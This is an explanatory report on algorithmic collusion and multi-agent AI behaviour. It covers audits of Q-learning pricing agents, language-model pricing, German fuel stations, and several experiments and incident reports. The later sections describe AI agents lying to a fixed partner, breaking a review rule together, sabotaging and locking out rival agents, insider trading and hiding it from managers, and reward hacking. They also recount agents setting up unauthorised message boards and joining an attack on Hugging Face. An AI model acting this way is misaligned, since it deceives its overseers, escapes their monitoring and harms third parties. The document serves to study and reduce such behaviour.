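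### An audit of 1,024 frozen pairs

By 2026, researchers had also questioned the forced price cut as a test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a result by den Boer and colleagues, who constructed policies that pass this test but are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. After the forced cut, the rival cuts its price too, both prices recover, and the deviation is unprofitable. Den Boer and colleagues concluded that a proper test must check every possible deviation by one agent. They did this for markets with two prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many policies to enumerate.

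Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the 15-price market for two million periods each, then froze the policies and ran several tests on the same pairs. They first confirmed the original findings. The average index was 0.668. When one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to the old pattern in 1,006.

Next they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. A rival that punishes only undercutting should not respond by cutting its price, but in 960 pairs the rival did so, on average to about 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same response in this market. The finding weakens the argument from overshooting, because agents that cut prices after any disturbance will also do so after a small price cut. It does not by itself rule out punishment, since agents could punish any departure from the agreed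 price, including a rise.

The return to high prices has a simpler explanation. Once both agents' policies are frozen, their last two prices determine their next two. From any of the 225 states, a pair of agents therefore follows a fixed path until it reaches constant prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting state led to the same prices or cycle. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern in 92% of their sessions and took it as evidence that the agents resume cooperation after a punishment.

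To find out how much of this came from training, the audit repeated the forced cut with pairs whose tables held random numbers. These pairs returned to their earlier price in 70.4% of trials, taking about 14 periods on average, while the trained pairs returned in 99.2% of trials, taking about five. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but random pairs usually returned too, so a return alone is weak evidence of a punishment strategy.

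In the re-pairing test, the index then fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a price drop from about 1.775 to about 1.53. It fell to 0.138 even for agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested agents against a scripted rival that charged a high price until undercut, then switched permanently to the competitive price. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had triggered this switch. This rival was also unfamiliar to the agents, so the result may partly reflect overfitting rather than an inability to take account of threats.

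### Would a better deviation pay?

Punishment deters undercutting only if it makes undercutting unprofitable. In the original test, an agent could deviate only by cutting its price for one period and then returning to its learned policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that this lost money in 92% of pairs. The average gain in the first period was 0.035, and the average discounted loss afterwards was 0.208.

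An agent need not return to its old policy, though. Once its partner's policy is frozen, the partner is part of the environment, and the agent faces a single-agent problem with 225 states. Dynamic programming solves this problem exactly by computing the best price in each state from the values of the states that follow. The resulting policy accounts for everything the partner will do.

Switching to a best response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by at most 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. At a price of 1.775, moving to the monopoly price would increase each agent's profit by only about 5%, so much of the gain from a best response probably comes at the partner's expense. The agents' policies therefore left them open to exploitation, but their partners had generally not learned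 to exploit them.

This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that about half of the sessions reached an equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that Calvano and colleagues checked only whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned policy. An agent that gains nothing this way could still profit from a longer series of price changes. Calvano and colleagues report that their calculation involved solving linear equations, which fits this interpretation because finding the best policy in every state is not a linear problem. But they also describe the results as best responses. Applying both calculations to the same policies would be the clearest way to resolve the question.

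The two experiments also trained their agents differently. The audit used a fixed number of periods and moved the agents to a random state every 10,000 periods. When the audit trained five new pairs under the original rules, the best deviation still gained 10.4% on average, which suggests that part of the 17.5% gain came from incomplete training. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

The audit makes a strong case that the forced price cut cannot establish deterrence, but it does not explain everything in the original study. All of its tests used γ = 0.95, so they do not address why prices fell, as a punishment account would predict, when agents cared less about the future. The audit also covers only one market and only agents that store their estimates in a table. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites work by Hettich in which agents with neural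 networks reached high prices faster, but that result does not show whether those agents learn to punish.

### Cases where agents do learn to punish

In a smaller market, a Q-learning agent learned a rule that deters undercutting. The market in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) has six prices, from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers who buy from the cheaper seller and pay no more than 4. The agent charges 4 if, in the last period, both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1.

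If both sellers charge 4, each earns 120. A seller that undercuts at 3 earns 180 once. If it then joins the agent at a price of 1, both earn 30 for one period before returning to 4. Cooperation is at least as profitable if

120 + 120γ ≥ 180 + 30γ

which holds when γ is two thirds or more. Normann and colleagues report that nobody can profitably exploit this agent when it plays against a copy of itself. The market has only 36 possible pairs of past prices, compared with 225 in the larger one, so the agent could gain experience of each far more easily. This may be why it learned a coherent rule, although the two markets also differ in other ways.

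Normann and colleagues then let people decide whether to use the trained agent in a laboratory market. The 300 participants played five repeated games. Some could hand over all pricing decisions for a game, others could consult the agent and override its advice, and a third group set prices alone. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the agent than in the group without it. People often overrode the agent's advice or undercut its prices, and fewer of them chose to use it as the experiment went on. An agent that colludes well with a copy of itself may therefore fail to raise market prices if people can decide when to use it.

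In a simulated financial market, Q-learning traders kept their profits above the competitive level through two different mechanisms, depending on how much random trading others did (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, cited in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*). The traders had private information and earned more as a group by trading on it cautiously, because large orders move the price. When there was little random trading, the agents could treat an unusual price as a sign that someone had traded too aggressively, and they responded with aggressive trading of their own. When random trading made prices too noisy for this, a learning bias had a similar effect. Agents that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stopped trying such trades and never learned that they were profitable on average.

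### Language models that were never trained on prices

Fish and colleagues tested language models in essentially the same two-seller market. The models had not been trained in this market or alongside each other, so they serve as a comparison for agents trained together. In each of 300 periods, each model received the recent prices and its own sales, profits and notes, then set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The main experiment used GPT-4, and the researchers report that the results also hold with the more recent GPT-5.2.

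The models reached prices above the competitive level within the 300 periods, whereas Q-learning agents need hundreds of thousands. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. The first repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and encouraged risky experiments. Prices were high under both but clearly higher under the first, with profits close to those of a monopoly.

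The models wrote out their reasoning and plans, and those given the first set of instructions mentioned avoiding price wars more often. To find out whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and deleted its other notes. The models then set substantially higher prices. This is evidence that plans to avoid price wars contributed to the high prices. It doesn't show whether a price cut would have started a price war, although the models tended to follow each other's price cuts and rises over several periods.

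Joint training is therefore not necessary for high prices. The language models may have learned a general idea of price wars from their training text, in which case separating them from a familiar partner would not remove it. The re-pairing test may be much less informative for language models than it is for Q-learning agents.

### German fuel stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They studied German fuel stations around 2017, when pricing software became widely available. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt, lasting changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures changed at about the same time.

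Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting pricing algorithms. In local markets with two stations, margins rose if both had adopted them, but not if only one had. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* also cites similar findings from online sellers of over-the-counter medicines and from e-commerce marketplaces.

Comparing monopolies with duopolies suggests that the increase came from the way the prices of the two stations in a duopoly affected each other. If the software only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. But stations that adopt software may differ in other ways from those that don't. Assad and colleagues tried to account for this by using decisions made at fuel brands' headquarters, which should depend less on conditions around any one station.

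Even if the effect is causal, it does not show what the software was doing. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, stopped experimenting before discovering that cuts would be profitable, or not learned at all. Chica and colleagues cite theoretical work by Brown and MacKay showing that simple pricing rules can raise prices without coordination. For example, a program that quickly matches every price cut leaves its competitor little to gain from cutting. Two firms might also buy their software from the same supplier. Normann and colleagues mention a US case in which the Justice Department argued that competing hotels had delegated their pricing to one provider.

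Price records cannot easily separate these explanations, because nobody forces a station to change its price at random or replaces its competitor's program with an unfamiliar one. A competitor's response to an accidental price cut would not be enough, since the simulated agents responded in the same way to cuts and rises. Researchers also usually don't know what algorithm a firm uses. Normann and colleagues cite a survey from Calzolari and Hanspach (2025) in which 27% of the companies selling repricing software said that their algorithms learn for themselves.

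Fish and colleagues cite more recent work covering a wider range of firms by Adams and others (2026), who found that the AI-related share of pricing jobs had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Markups also grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Higher markups could come from weaker competition, but also from lower costs or a better understanding of what customers will pay. The fuel-station study is more useful for diagnosis because it compares stations according to whether a nearby competitor also adopted the software.

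### What regulators can infer

If margins rise after all the competitors in a market adopt pricing software, a regulator has good reason to investigate, but the rise does not prove that the firms agreed to anything or that their programs learned to punish price cuts. Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and programs may learn to keep prices high without any such agreement. In a separate article on competition policy, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues describe algorithmic collusion as a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess.

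The audit does not show that such programs are harmless either. Its agents charged high prices in all the tests with their original partners, and customers are no better off if the reason is that the sellers failed to find a profitable way to undercut each other. If regulators counted only learned punishment as a problem, they would ignore much of the harm in these simulations.

Investigators could learn much more from the pricing programs than from the prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of the industry, which they cannot do with a human manager. As in the tests on frozen policies, investigators could force prices up as well as down, pair the program with unfamiliar rivals and calculate whether a better policy could exploit it. A program that keeps prices high with new partners, responds specifically to undercutting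 and leaves no profitable deviation would provide much stronger evidence of learned punishment than the forced price cut alone. Investigators would still need a realistic model of the market, since the same algorithm can behave differently when the number of prices or the amount of noise changes.

The diagnosis also affects what a remedy can achieve. If coordination depends on familiar partners, disrupting established pairings should lower prices, for example by retraining the programs or admitting a new competitor. But Calvano and colleagues found that agents that kept learning rebuilt most of their coordination, so the benefit may be temporary. A firm remains responsible for its own software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told an antitrust conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as Fish and colleagues report.

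## Experiments with groups of language models

Language models can learn in two ways. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a text. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model's behaviour can still change as messages, results and notes accumulate in its context, the text it responds to. Fish and colleagues' models had never trained in the pricing market, but they could learn there in the second way, from recent prices and their own notes.

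A language model's behavior can still change over a long interaction when its weights are fixed, unlike that of a Q-learning agent with learning switched off, which follows the same rule in each state. Deleting the language model's memory removes what it learned in context, but habits stored in the weights remain and carry over to new partners. Studying the effects of joint training therefore requires experiments in which the weights change while models interact. Experiments in which trained models interact with fixed weights serve as a comparison.

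### Three dilemmas for language models

Language models have learned from human writing, which might make them more cooperative than grid-world agents that begin with random moves. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether cooperative habits survive standard reinforcement learning. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

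The first is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The models' training data probably included descriptions of this game, so the instructions leave out its name and call the two actions A and B.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players know all the values. Each player states how many of each item it wants. If the requests add up to more than the supply, they share the items in proportion to their requests.

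The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages. The players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. Before the next round, they see each other's hands and requests.

Together, the players do best if the one with the winning hand takes all the coins. If each has the winning hand once in two rounds, both then earn 100 points. A greedy player asks for all ten coins every time. The rules give these totals for two rounds, with the row player's points first:

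| | Partner cooperates | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **Is greedy** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation. Whatever the partner does, a player gains only 5 points by being greedy, and the partner loses 50.

### How training led to greed

Piche and colleagues used a multi-agent version of GRPO, a method that has the model play a group of games under the same random conditions and makes moves more likely if they led to returns above the group's average. The model trained by self-play, with one set of weights playing both sides. To save computing power, they trained only an adapter, a small add-on to each model.

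In all three games, the models' average rewards converged to what two greedy players would earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above that level and drifted down towards it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models went directly from playing poorly to playing greedily. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other which hand they held, but then asked for all the coins.

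Training through interaction made the models less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, although they were fairly cooperative at the start. This result is especially informative because most of the grid-world agents in earlier experiments had no habit of cooperating to lose.

To produce cooperative agents for comparison, Piche and colleagues trained models on the sum of both players' rewards in Trust-and-Split. These agents earned the maximum possible when paired with each other. The game and the basic learning method stayed the same, so the greedy behavior depended on individual rewards. But the cooperative agents kept cooperating with greedy partners, who took advantage of them. In larger groups, a summed reward would also bring back the credit assignment problem and the risk of lazy agents.

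### Changing the learning rule

Piche and colleagues also adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which keeps each agent's own reward but changes how the agent learns from it. It belongs to a family of methods that take account of how an agent's behaviour affects what its co-players learn. An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than the average for that situation. Standard training reinforces agent 1's move in round t according to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

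A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

Here A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage in the same round, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The extra term reinforces moves that help the other agent if earlier rounds went well for agent 1, and moves that hurt the other agent if they went badly. The agents therefore learn to reciprocate. In about half of the training games, the agent played against an earlier version of itself.

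In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat. In Split No-Comm, they earned about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation, and one defection by a partner could make them defect for the rest of the game. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with cooperative agents, but almost always defected against greedy ones. In six of the eight training runs, the agents learned to ask for the coins only when they held the winning hand.

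Either a summed reward or a different learning rule could therefore prevent mutual greed in Trust-and-Split. As in the stag hunt, preventing it by changing the reward does not rule out the learning rule as a cause, or vice versa. However, only the agents trained with the different learning rule, Advantage Alignment, protected themselves when a greedy agent joined the game.

### Learning to mislead a fixed partner

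In a separate experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model whose weights stayed fixed. After roughly 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to gain at its partner's expense. In some conversations, it misstated which hand beats which and claimed that its own hand won. GPT-5 nano accepted the false claim and the accompanying unfair division.

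In self-play, by contrast, the agents had been honest about their hands. The difference is most likely due to the training partner, since an agent gains by lying only if its partner believes the lie, and not if the partner asks for every coin whatever it is told. The negotiating agents of Lewis and colleagues similarly learned to be stubborn with a partner that gave in too easily.

The experiment shows that exploitation can develop when only one of the agents is learning. Piche and colleagues also see it as evidence that even advanced commercial models can be exploited, but a single training run against a small model set to low reasoning effort is too little evidence for that claim.

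They then trained new agents in the same way against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, and the new agents learned to cooperate. The frozen agents were the six that had learned to achieve high joint payoffs, so the result shows how well the method resists exploitation when it works, but not how often it works.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

The agents in these games score points by their own moves, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience. Each task starts from a real product description, political candidate's biography or news article. The model writes two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. GPT-4o-mini then plays twenty people with different biographies, who comment on the two versions and choose one.

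In the simpler of two training methods, the model learns to reproduce the version that most of the audience preferred. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on 1,024 new documents per task. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source document and flagged harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

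| Task and type of harm | Model | Wins against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
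| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

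El and Zou's summary gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute changes in the table. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, means that GPT-4o flagged about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts instead of 17. This difference is much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the test. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing by Llama is about three more pitches in 1,024, which could be noise, since three runs of the test on the untrained Llama model gave rates from 1.8% to 2.5%.

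Another weakness is that GPT-4o's judgements may be unreliable. El and Zou checked 100 messages by hand, 20 for each type of harm, and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though it missed four of the ten messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour. When only 1% or 2% of messages are harmful, even a low rate of false alarms could account for many of the flags. The check included only ten harmless messages for each type of harm, which is too few to rule this out.

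The results also depended on the audience. With the original audience, the rate of flagged messages rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both training methods. El and Zou then replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, education, income and so on) and repeated the training. The models again won more often, but the rate of flagged messages rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation increased with both audiences. With the second audience, election disinformation did not increase on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

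Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the model's success rate with simulated customers.

El and Zou attribute the harms to competition, but their experiment does not isolate its effect. Both versions of each message came from the same model, and no rival was learning at the same time. The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained on the audience's rating of one message at a time, which might have learned to exaggerate just as much. A more direct explanation is that training rewarded approval from a simulated audience that could not check the facts. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise false claims and so reduce the problem.

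### A rule that invited agents to break it

Agents can also learn to break rules together without any change to their weights, as an experiment in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) showed. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and builds on it.

Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both complete a task, such as analysing code or extracting records, exchange short messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages can carry only about 1,000 in total, so the complete log never arrives and the rule always requires rejection.

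Each correct verdict on whether an agent's work was right adds 10 points to a shared reward. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct and write private notes for later. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the work was right about 87% of the time. Without the log, accepting it therefore earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3, so the agents could follow the rule only by giving up reward.

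The agents start out following the rule and drift away from it. Across ten models, 93.6% of the ten-episode sequences included at least one episode in which both agents accepted without the log. A Polish newspaper article on the study, Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują*, adds that this happened in 66% of all episodes. It also describes three ways in which the pairs got there:

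- They openly agreed to accept each other's work. This was the most common route for Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 90% of its trials.
- One agent accepted first and earned the reward, and the other then followed. This accounted for 62.5% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna.
- Both agents decided separately to ignore the rule, without discussing it. This accounted for 68% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6.

Deleting the agents' memory ended the behaviour, according to the newspaper, so the agents must have learned it in context. They may have done so through their own notes. In the published records of the Qwen3.6 model, 98 of 100 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. However, the feedback could have led to both the notes and the acceptances, so this does not prove that the notes caused the acceptances. Fish and colleagues tested a similar link more directly by replacing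 their pricing models' plans and measuring the effect on prices.

When the researchers rewarded Gemini 3.7 Flash for accepting work, whether or not it was correct, its collusion rate reportedly fell from 72% to zero, although a model pursuing only points should have accepted more. The newspaper concludes that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by the larger aim of judging the work correctly. That is plausible, but the result concerns one model.

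### Training agents to keep to the rule

Luo and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour by training the weights. An obvious approach is to penalise agents for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ points. If the other agent is right with probability p, accepting without evidence still earns more on average whenever

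λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty must therefore grow as the agents become more reliable, from more than about 11 points at p = 0.87 to more than 36 at p = 0.95.

PROVE, their training method, avoids this by rewarding agents for following the evidence rule. An agent that accepts work without the complete log loses 1 point, even if the work is correct. Rejecting without the log scores 0. Once the log arrives, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent cannot do best by rejecting everything. During training, the agents still see the original feedback, which marks most of their rejections as wrong.

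The training also has to assign credit correctly. In one of Luo and colleagues' illustrations, four runs of the same tasks score −1, −2, −1 and −1. A method that gives each run a single score would treat the three −1 runs as better than average and reinforce everything the agents did in them, including the improper acceptance that lost each run a point. PROVE instead compares each verdict with the verdicts at the same point in the other runs.

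It also rewards agents for solving their own tasks. Without this reward, their success rate after four rounds of training was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

Luo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. Both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes before training and in 1.0% afterwards. Their success rate on their own tasks hardly changed, going from 87.0% to 86.5%. The improvement persisted when they reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

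The trained agents still wrote notes relaxing the rule after 32% of the rejections marked wrong in the feedback, down from 78% before training, but they rarely acted on these notes. After such a note, they accepted without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the untrained agents.

These results come from a single environment with one review rule, and the method depends on a program that can check whether the complete log has arrived. Luo and colleagues also tested a version of the game in which the agents could send the whole log. Across both versions, the trained agents still accepted in 27% of the cases where the complete log had not arrived, down from 80%. In some of these cases, the log had arrived in a different format or with small parts missing.

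The trained model colluded less than all ten models in the original study, which colluded at rates of 14% to 85% on the same task sequences. This shows that training can reduce collusion, but it is not a fair ranking of the models, because the other ten had not trained on the game.

### Is it collusion if the partner hardly matters?

Luo and colleagues also paired trained agents with untrained ones. The table shows how often the reviewing agent accepted without the log:

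| Reviewing agent | Untrained partner | Trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| **Trained** | 8.5% | 5.5% |

An untrained agent accepted almost as often when its partner nearly always rejected its work. By contrast, the pricing algorithms' high prices mostly collapsed when agents met new partners. The payoffs explain the difference, because an agent that accepts without the log usually gains points whatever the other agent does, so it doesn't need to reach an agreement or expect the favour in return.

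For this model, much of what the researchers call collusion may be two agents responding separately to the same feedback. The label fits the first route better, since those agents openly agreed to break the rule. The agents' principal is worse off either way, because reviews that accept nearly everything catch few mistakes. Before training, the Qwen agents rejected a quarter of the faulty work they reviewed, and afterwards they rejected 70%. The remedy may differ, though, because changing partners would do little for agents that break the rule independently. Training one agent in a pair was enough to prevent most joint acceptances.

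The habit may also outlast its cause. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Cahyono (2026) in which agents kept accepting unverified work after the researcher removed the incentive and replaced the partner.

### Prices and shared code

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments with groups of the company's fully trained Claude models. In one, three to eight agents sold goods that they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to coordinate almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

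The explicit agreements are strong evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with equal costs may also charge the same price. To tell collusion from competition, we would need to know how far the prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own programs as those of a rival.

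Anthropic ran 120 such four-hour episodes for each model it tested. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking out the others or without a resolution. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first locked out its rivals and later restored their access.

The conflict arose because the three users had given incompatible instructions, and only one user's could be followed. Better behaviour by the agents could limit the damage but not satisfy everyone. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

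Copies of a model can also cause problems by making the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected together, which greatly reduced their rewards. In another test, agents competing for limited computing capacity flooded the system with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Such choices can look coordinated even if they come only from the agents' shared weights and similar instructions.

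### Offers of secret help and the effect of teamwork

Other experiments test whether finished models will join a secret alliance when offered the means. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a private communication channel or secret strategic advice in two games, one of them a text version of Cleanup. The offer described the help as unfair to the other players, and the models were free to refuse. Ten of the twelve accepted both kinds of help at least 98% of the time.

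The two models that had always refused the private channel accepted it when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same help in neutral terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted in 58% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all of them. A model that refuses in one test may therefore only be reacting to the word "unfair". The researchers counted every acceptance as undesirable, but some models may have treated the offer as a legitimate part of a game about bluffing.

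Secret coordination may also vary widely between models. In the simulated auctions of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, the share of games with strong signs of illegal conduct ranged from 19% to 75%. Only one language model, o3, judged the games, and it was also one of the models tested.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three, using seven open models. The agents managed a simulated investment portfolio and received a secret tip about an upcoming merger. In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade, and the third made the decision and reported to a manager. The agents had no instructions to use the tip or hide it.

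| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded and kept hiding the reason when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams made insider trades at nearly twice the rate of single agents. After trading, however, the two hid the reason at similar rates, about 88% for single agents and 91% for teams. They therefore differed mainly in the decision to trade. Dividing the work could explain this difference, because the agent that makes the decision receives a colleague's recommendation, which may make the trade seem more acceptable. The comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of discussion.

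Onyame and colleagues also trained the models to be honest, using general examples, none from the trading simulation. This reduced the teams' rate of insider trading from 68% to 37%, although the agents had not trained as a team.

### What joint training adds

Already trained language models have fixed prices, broken a review rule and sabotaged one another's work without having been trained together in these settings, so joint training is not necessary for collusion or conflict between them. It could still make such behaviour more common or harder to remove, because behaviour learned in training is stored in the weights and persists after the context is cleared.

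Piche and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training through interaction can make models less cooperative, since their models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma after training than before. PROVE also trained models through interaction but made them more reliable. Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own gains, while PROVE rewarded each agent for following the rule.

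None of these studies measures the effect of joint training itself. To do that, researchers would need to train the same model under the same reward with different partners, some learning and some frozen, and then compare the results in new groups. The finished models may not provide a clean comparison either, because developers may have trained some of them with other agents before the experiments.

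## Incident reports from AI laboratories

A company that trains language models has records that outside researchers rarely see, including the reasoning its agents wrote during training. After an incident, it can search these records to find when a behaviour began. But unless the company also repeats the training without the suspected cause, it is inferring that cause from records, much as an accident investigator does, and has not tested it experimentally.

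The most detailed account of this kind is a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. It describes agents that were supposed to work alone but exchanged messages through channels nobody had given them.

### The message boards

OpenAI's agents worked in separate computing environments, but many of them could install software from the same internal store. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes. They added their own, and the store gradually became a message board.

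A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the store as a message board, and decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI replaced the store in early July after an outage, which erased the messages. Within days, agents in a new round of tests had set up another board.

The new tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents reached systems outside OpenAI, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and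 datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The agents were not being trained in these tests, so any habits they brought with them had formed earlier. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained while the first board was in use. Its copies could therefore influence one another's rewards during training, although OpenAI had given them independent tasks.

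### How OpenAI explains the behaviour

OpenAI traces the message boards to training with a collaboration tool. In some tasks, the tool lets a model start a few subagents, give each one part of the work and exchange information with them. Training encourages working with other agents because it is useful in these tasks.

In other tasks, the collaboration tool was switched off, but agents sometimes left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves or to test how a system worked. Some agents that found these notes inferred that other agents were present and started using the same place to communicate. OpenAI believes that they were generalising from the collaboration tool. In its hypothetical example, an agent posts the answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19.

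An agent that gets a correct answer by reading the notes can earn the same reward as one that works it out, and the reward then reinforces reading the notes. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced improvised communication in rare cases, and that this probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the July tests.

OpenAI examined one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model to see how the behaviour developed. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, became much more common. In an invented example, 10 in every 10,000 attempts might involve unauthorised messages throughout training, while the number involving serious ones rises from 1 to 6.

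If training had reinforced all improvised communication, the overall rate should have risen, but it stayed constant. Training may have reinforced only the messages that helped agents find answers, while less useful notes became rarer. Alternatively, the agents may have become more capable, or the board may have accumulated more information worth sharing. Both trends fit all of these explanations.

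Other kinds of cheating also increased during the research model's training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate software by comparing its own program's outputs with those of a hidden original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Agents also became more likely to probe the systems around them for tools they were not meant to use. The rise in serious communication may therefore be part of a wider increase in reward hacking.

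### Unsolved tasks and long working times

OpenAI found that 93% of the ExploitGym tasks discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved, although such tasks made up only 22% of the full set (198 of 898). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

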